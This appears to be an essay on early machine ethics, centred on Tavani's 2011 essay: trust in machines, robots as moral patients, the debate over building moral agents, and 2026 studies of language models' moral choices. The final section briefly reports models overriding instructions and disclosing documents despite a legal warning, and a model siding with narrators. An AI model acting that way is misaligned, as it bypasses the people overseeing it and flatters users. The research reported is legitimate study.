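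Buechner leaves much of the argument about selves to a forthcoming book. But he also points out that even readers who reject that argument may think we can only rely on an inanimate object, such as a car, and that trusting it is a category mistake. If so, the tenant's trust in the payment program becomes hard to distinguish from trust in the bank that runs it, which would be a much weaker result than Tavani wanted.

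Juri Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, gives Tavani some support. He finds that some well-known arguments for applying "trust" only to agents are inconclusive. He also thinks critics have overlooked a drawback of this restriction: it limits our ability to *distrust* anything else. A tenant whose rent has gone missing twice may want to say that she distrusts the program, and this seems to mean more than that she expects it to fail again.

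In *Levels of Trust in the Context of Machine Ethics*, Tavani (2015) builds on the 2011 model. He says humans and artificial agents can have trust relationships, but he thinks a full account has to distinguish levels of trust. He uses Moor's four kinds of ethical agent to set out four "loosely corresponding" levels and illustrates each with a hypothetical scenario. The levels reflect how autonomous the artificial agent is, how much risk the human takes, and whether the two interact directly or indirectly.

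This scheme is weak because Moor's categories describe only the agent, while risk and type of interaction also depend on the situation. A cash machine and an autopilot are both implicit ethical agents, but a customer who trusts the cash machine may lose $100, while a passenger who trusts the autopilot may lose her life. The passenger therefore needs far stronger evidence before she trusts the machine. Tavani can answer that he claimed only a loose match. But then his three factors mostly determine how far to trust a machine, and people could use them without Moor's categories.

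### Can a robot deserve moral consideration?

In the essay's notes, Tavani also touches on how people should treat machines. In one, he reports that Floridi and Sanders regard artificial agents, and indeed all "information entities", as moral patients, whether or not they are full moral agents. In another, he mentions the philosopher Hans Jonas, who was concerned about nuclear technology's effects on the environment and future generations. Jonas asked whether technology had introduced new objects of moral consideration that required a new ethical framework. Tavani doesn't claim in either note that robots are among these objects, but in 2018 he argued that some robots are.

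Tavani's claim covers only social robots, which have physical bodies and interact socially with people. Paro, a robotic baby seal, is an early example. He prefers the term "moral consideration" to "rights" because moral consideration comes in degrees, while an entity either has a particular right or doesn't. He argues that a robot doesn't have to be a moral agent to deserve moral consideration. Young children and animals can't be held morally accountable for what they do, but people still have obligations to them.

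Tavani rejects two common ways of deciding which robots qualify. One is to look for a property such as consciousness or sentience, but philosophers disagree about which property matters and have trouble proving that even other humans have it. The other is to look at how people relate to a robot and how it appears to them. Tavani replies that some important relationships don't depend on appearance, since people can trust software that has no body.

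He turns instead to Jonas, who believed that modern technology had changed ethics by changing what people can do. Human actions can now affect people on the other side of the world and generations not yet born, so Jonas thought that ethics could no longer deal only with how people treat each other here and now. Tavani applies this to robots with an argument that he credits largely to Carr:

1. Humans have direct moral obligations to each other, and human existence is being-in-the-world. Humans therefore have direct obligations to human beings-in-the-world.
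2. Being-in-the-world is now being-in-the-technological-world. Humans therefore have direct obligations to being-in-the-technological-world.
3. Social robots are an increasingly significant part of the technological world. Humans therefore have direct obligations to social robots.

The argument goes wrong between the first two steps and the third. It begins with obligations to people who live in a world and ends with obligations to things the world contains. I may have obligations to everyone who lives in a city without having any to its bridges. The same reasoning would seem to give us obligations to power grids, which are a more significant part of the technological world than robotic seals.

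Tavani anticipates the worry that his argument covers too much, and answers that it applies only to social robots that can qualify as moral patients. But he meant the argument to show whether any robot can be a moral patient. He also wants a robot's moral standing to be independent of its usefulness to people, yet one of his main reasons for granting that standing is that social robots give humans new powers to act.

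A more basic objection is that nothing can go well or badly *for* a robot that feels nothing. Steve Torrance, in *Ethics and Consciousness in Artificial Agents*, considers an "Organic view" on which humanoid robots based on current computing technology are unlikely to be sentient and are therefore not appropriate objects of intrinsic moral concern. This fits Jonas's example of future generations, who will be able to suffer from what people do now. Tavani responds by asking about David, the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, who behaves as if he feels pain. Tavani thinks it reasonable at least to consider whether such a robot deserves moral consideration. David's behavior is a good reason for caution in his case, but this argument relies on the robot's appearance, which Tavani had found inadequate as a general criterion. It also offers little support for obligations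 to a robot that nobody has reason to think can suffer.

Wallach and Allen had much less to say about moral patients, and the philosopher David Gunkel accused them of raising the subject and then backing away from it. In a review of Gunkel's *The Machine Question*, Allen replied that an agent need not be a patient, just as a person can be a good surgeon without ever having had an operation. The comparison is imperfect because the surgeon could still need an operation someday, while a machine without feelings could never be a moral patient. But Allen is right that Gunkel needs a specific argument for why a moral agent must also be a moral patient. Without one, engineers can work on how a care robot should treat people before the question of how to treat the robot is settled.

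## Where does the essay stand in early machine ethics, and how has its question fared since?

Machine ethics had been an organized field for about six years when Tavani's essay came out in 2011, but the idea is older. *Machine Ethics: Do Androids Dream of Being Good People?* recounts that Mitchell Waldrop called for a theory and practice of machine ethics in *AI Magazine* in 1987. Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" in 2000. The Andersons and colleagues presented an early paper at a 2004 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which devoted a symposium to the subject in 2005. *Moral Machines* followed in 2009, and Wallach later described it as an early attempt to map the new field.

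The Andersons' collection *Machine Ethics*, which grew out of the 2005 symposium, appeared in the same year as Tavani's essay. According to the contents list on the bookseller Fishpond's site, it includes the article by Allen, Wallach and Smit and chapters by Johnson, Floridi and McDermott, all of whom Tavani also cites. He was therefore drawing on authors whom the field's organizers considered important, though he doesn't cite the collection itself. His nine references do include a 2009 report on autonomous systems by Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, so engineers' professional bodies were also taking an interest by then.

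### Other responses to the book

Most early reviews were favorable. Times Higher Education called the book important, and Beavers summarized it chapter by chapter and called it a must-read. He found its suggestion of a "Moral Turing Test" provocative. A machine would pass this test if people couldn't tell its moral answers from a human's. He was also interested in the idea that machines might exceed human moral abilities. The two ideas conflict, because a machine that gave noticeably better answers than people would fail the test.

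The review closest to Tavani's, *MM reviewed in Metapsychology* (Tonkens 2009), came out two years earlier. Its complaint that Wallach and Allen treat moral agency superficially and mention machine consciousness only in passing is similar to Tavani's main complaint. Tonkens adds that they judge ethical theories by how easily engineers could implement them, when it matters more which theory is right, and that they never ask whether the moral codes they want to give machines would permit anyone to build those machines. A Kantian, for example, might object to creating a reasoning agent solely to serve people.

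In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Danielson made three criticisms besides his objection about double effect. The first is that the word "(ro)bots" groups together machines that raise different problems. Control software for a power grid may have to act before any person can. A program that collects personal data from the web doesn't have to act that quickly, so the company that runs it has no excuse for avoiding human oversight. Danielson also thinks privacy is easier to protect in software than in a physical robot, because programmers can tag data and log who looks at it.

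His second criticism is that Wallach and Allen make autonomy part of the definition of an AMA and then neglect solutions that don't involve it. Elevators are in effect robot trains, but they never face a trolley problem because their shafts keep people out of the way. Surgical robots can work in medicine because a surgeon controls them closely. This criticism of the book is the most serious one, because it bears on whether the world needs AMAs at all. But it applies less to a care robot, which has to work near people and may have to do so when no one is available to control it.

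Danielson also doubts that human ethics is the right model. A soldier can appeal to a right of self-defense, but a military robot can't because it is expendable, so it may need different rules about when to shoot. He suggests that people can learn more from their experience with dogs, which they trust to follow some rules under some temptations while the owner remains responsible. Tavani wants more attention to full moral agency, while Danielson thinks lesser agents will be more useful to study for the foreseeable future.

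Wallach and Allen say that questions about accountability don't solve the engineering problem. Danielson replies that these questions can determine what engineers should build. For example, data recorders were becoming common in trucks at the time because fleet owners may want evidence of how their drivers behaved. They were rare in private cars, whose owners usually drive them and have little interest in recording evidence against themselves.

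In *Moral Machines?* (2012), a critical essay in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, Michael Pritchard asks how artificial moral agents (AMAs) would develop morally. People hope that children will grow into full moral agents, and he asks whether there could be a comparable story about unfinished AMAs. Pritchard describes AMAs as machines that people can hold morally accountable, which goes beyond functional morality, but his question also applies to less ambitious machines. Parents may let a 14-year-old look after a younger child for an hour but not for a week, and a hospital would have to make a similar decision about a partly trained care robot. Wallach and Allen's idea of taking a machine through stages of childhood development is a way to train it, and doesn't settle how much to trust it in the meantime.

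These academic critics paid little attention to the possibility that machines might become more intelligent than people, but a December 2009 review on the blog *Bayesian Investor* called the book complacent about superhuman AI.

Tavani's notes and references suggest that he added two subjects to the discussion, trust (through his model with Buechner) and whether machines can be moral patients. Beavers mentions robot rights, but only when summarizing the book's last chapter.

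### Replies and influence

Wallach and Allen reposted Tonkens's review on their blog without answering it, and neither seems to have published a reply to Tavani. Allen did answer the philosopher Jonathan Dancy in a discussion in December 2011. Allen had written in *The Future of Moral Machines* that the prospect of machines following moral principles seemed remote. Dancy objected that a machine needs to choose what a wise person would choose, not to follow principles. Juries, for example, can tell whether someone was negligent without a general test to apply. Dancy thought a neural network might learn to make such choices from past cases, much as children do.

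Allen agreed with much of this. He suggested that ethical theories may mainly serve to identify features by which people can judge an action afterwards, such as its effect on welfare. He called the theories' principles "rules of thumb" and denied that any higher principle could settle every conflict between them. He pointed out that the book had discussed Dancy's idea about neural networks with approval. But he thought it would take a much more detailed argument about the risks to show that engineers shouldn't attempt even a limited moral machine.

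Tavani's essay seems to have had little influence. Apart from his own 2018 paper, it is hard to find a publication that cites it. The PhilPapers catalogue shows 92 downloads, probably by people who followed a link to the publisher. Tavani has probably reached more readers through his textbook *Ethics and Technology*, which has a section on machine ethics and moral machines. Later writers returned to several of his questions, but they could have found them in earlier work by Moor, Johnson or Himma.

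### The dispute over building AMAs

In 2019 Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined six reasons that machine ethicists give for building AMAs, and found all of them inadequate. They built on earlier critics, including Tonkens. They want developers to concentrate on making machines safe and reliable instead, and they say machine ethicists must provide better reasons for building AMAs.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define an AMA as a robot that reasons about moral questions without real-time human input, and whose reasoning is meant to go beyond safety and security. Suppose a care robot reminds a patient to take his medicine and he refuses. If missing a dose would be dangerous, a safety rule that makes the robot call a nurse is enough. If missing it would only make him uncomfortable, either the robot must weigh his comfort against his right to refuse, or its designers must decide in advance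 for every patient. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that a nurse should make this decision too, which is a good answer if a nurse is available.

Several machine ethicists wrote a joint response, each explaining their own position. Poulsen (2019) wants robots to be explicit AMAs wherever this is possible and sensible. He doesn't consider it sensible where a robot's ethical decisions would overlap with safety measures and cause someone physical or psychological harm. By putting safety first, he concedes part of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's case.

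Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied at greater length in 2020. They conclude that there are strong reasons to keep developing AMAs responsibly. They also want to replace the general question of whether to build AMAs with more specific ones: which kinds to build, where to use them and for what purposes. This is an improvement, because the answer may well differ between an elevator and a care robot.

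Robert Sparrow's objection in "Why Machines Cannot Be Moral" (2021) would apply even to a well-chosen use. He argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. A woman deciding whether to move her father into a nursing home may listen to a friend who once faced the same choice, but the same words from a machine wouldn't have the same force. He concludes that engineers could at best produce a shallow imitation of ethics.

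His argument is more convincing for personal advice than for decisions that follow a public standard. If a hospital's software ranks patients for treatment, the fairness of the ranking matters much more to them than the life history of whoever produced it. People can also keep machines out of some decisions altogether. Danielson's review cites an earlier paper in which Sparrow argued that a few soldiers could not oversee large numbers of armed robots. Sparrow doubted that AMAs would be ready in time and called for a ban on such weapons.

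### Moral decisions by language models

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a program that gave moral verdicts on situations users described in ordinary language. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) classes it as bottom-up and reports that it learned from 1.7 million human judgments. Dancy had imagined something similar ten years earlier. Delphi was easy to mislead, however. In *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, a Carnegie Council podcast with Wallach, Allen says it rated mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, and genocide to save a certain number of people as acceptable. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it rated spending $15 million on children's Christmas presents as acceptable but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

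Allen complained that Delphi's developers had ignored the hybrid approach, but the current version of their paper discusses it. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) cites Wallach and Allen, warns that a purely bottom-up system can absorb the prejudices of the people who supply its data, and says that machine morality would ideally combine learning with top-down constraints. How to add those constraints was still an open question.

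Large language models are harder to classify. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats them as bottom-up AMAs because its experiments supply no moral rules. But developers often train such models to follow written principles, and leaving rules out of a prompt doesn't remove what the model has already learned from them. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) takes a top-down approach. It sets up one version of GPT-4o to respond as a deontologist and another as a utilitarian, and finds that both reliably do so. Both versions still rely on what GPT-4o learned from its training data. Wallach and Allen had thought that a lack of such background knowledge was one of the main obstacles to top-down design.

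Models can give the expected kind of answer more easily than they can decide consistently. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models, all since superseded, on three scenarios. In one, the model monitors an industrial site with a chemical leak and is under instructions to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that it should act at once. The other two involve selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and answering a question about a financial company's data policies.

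Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each of five levels of seriousness. In the mildest version of the leak the chemicals are contained, and in the worst they poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They tested each model 100 times on each of the 25 combinations, and another 1,000 times per scenario with extra information that made one choice clearly right. The total was 3,500 trials per scenario and 10,500 per model.

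Rewording a scenario without changing any morally relevant fact often changed the decision. For eight of the nine models, it shifted how often the model took the action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest shift was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Success in one scenario also didn't predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had an overall score of 0.99 out of 1 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the data policies.

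The overall scores need to be read with care because they combine stability under paraphrase with three other measures, which are whether decisions move in one direction as the stakes rise, how far they are from a coin flip, and whether the model gets the clear cases right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 on the data policies, among the highest results for that scenario. But it scored 0.43 on the clear cases. That measure is twice the share of correct choices minus one, so the model was right only a little over 70% of the time. Its decisions favored openness so strongly that it disclosed details even after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors.

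Libert and colleagues suggest that such models aren't yet something anyone can meaningfully align with human values. Three scripted scenarios, each with a single yes-or-no decision, are too few to support this, but they do show that one good decision by these models was weak evidence that the next would be good.

Training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had a small model argue each one from five ethical perspectives, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. The model then compared its own arguments in pairs, and the researchers rewarded it for the better ones. On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, the share of verdicts that changed when the options appeared in reverse order fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model's accuracy at choosing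 the right moral for a fable also fell, from 56.5% to 53.4%. When given both sides of an everyday conflict, it still sided with whoever was telling the story about 44% of the time.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model is being inconsistent. Li and colleagues gave 12 older models a version of the trolley problem in which saving a human meant sacrificing an android, and every model chose the human at least 94% of the time. When the models had to shoot an android to get information needed for human safety, seven of the 12 usually refused. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' reasoning depends on context more than on principle. But people who accept the principle of double effect could treat these cases differently, so the pattern could reflect a principle that the experiment didn't test.

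Researchers disagree less about whether such results show that a machine is a moral agent. *TPvG* (2026), which studies how models' moral decisions change with the task's format, explicitly does not treat their outputs as evidence of moral agency. Libert and colleagues adopt a distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A model could perform well by imitating moral reasoning and then fail on an unfamiliar case. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by its philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and other universities argues that current tests can't prove competence. The university gives the allocation of organs for transplant as an example of a decision that would require such proof.
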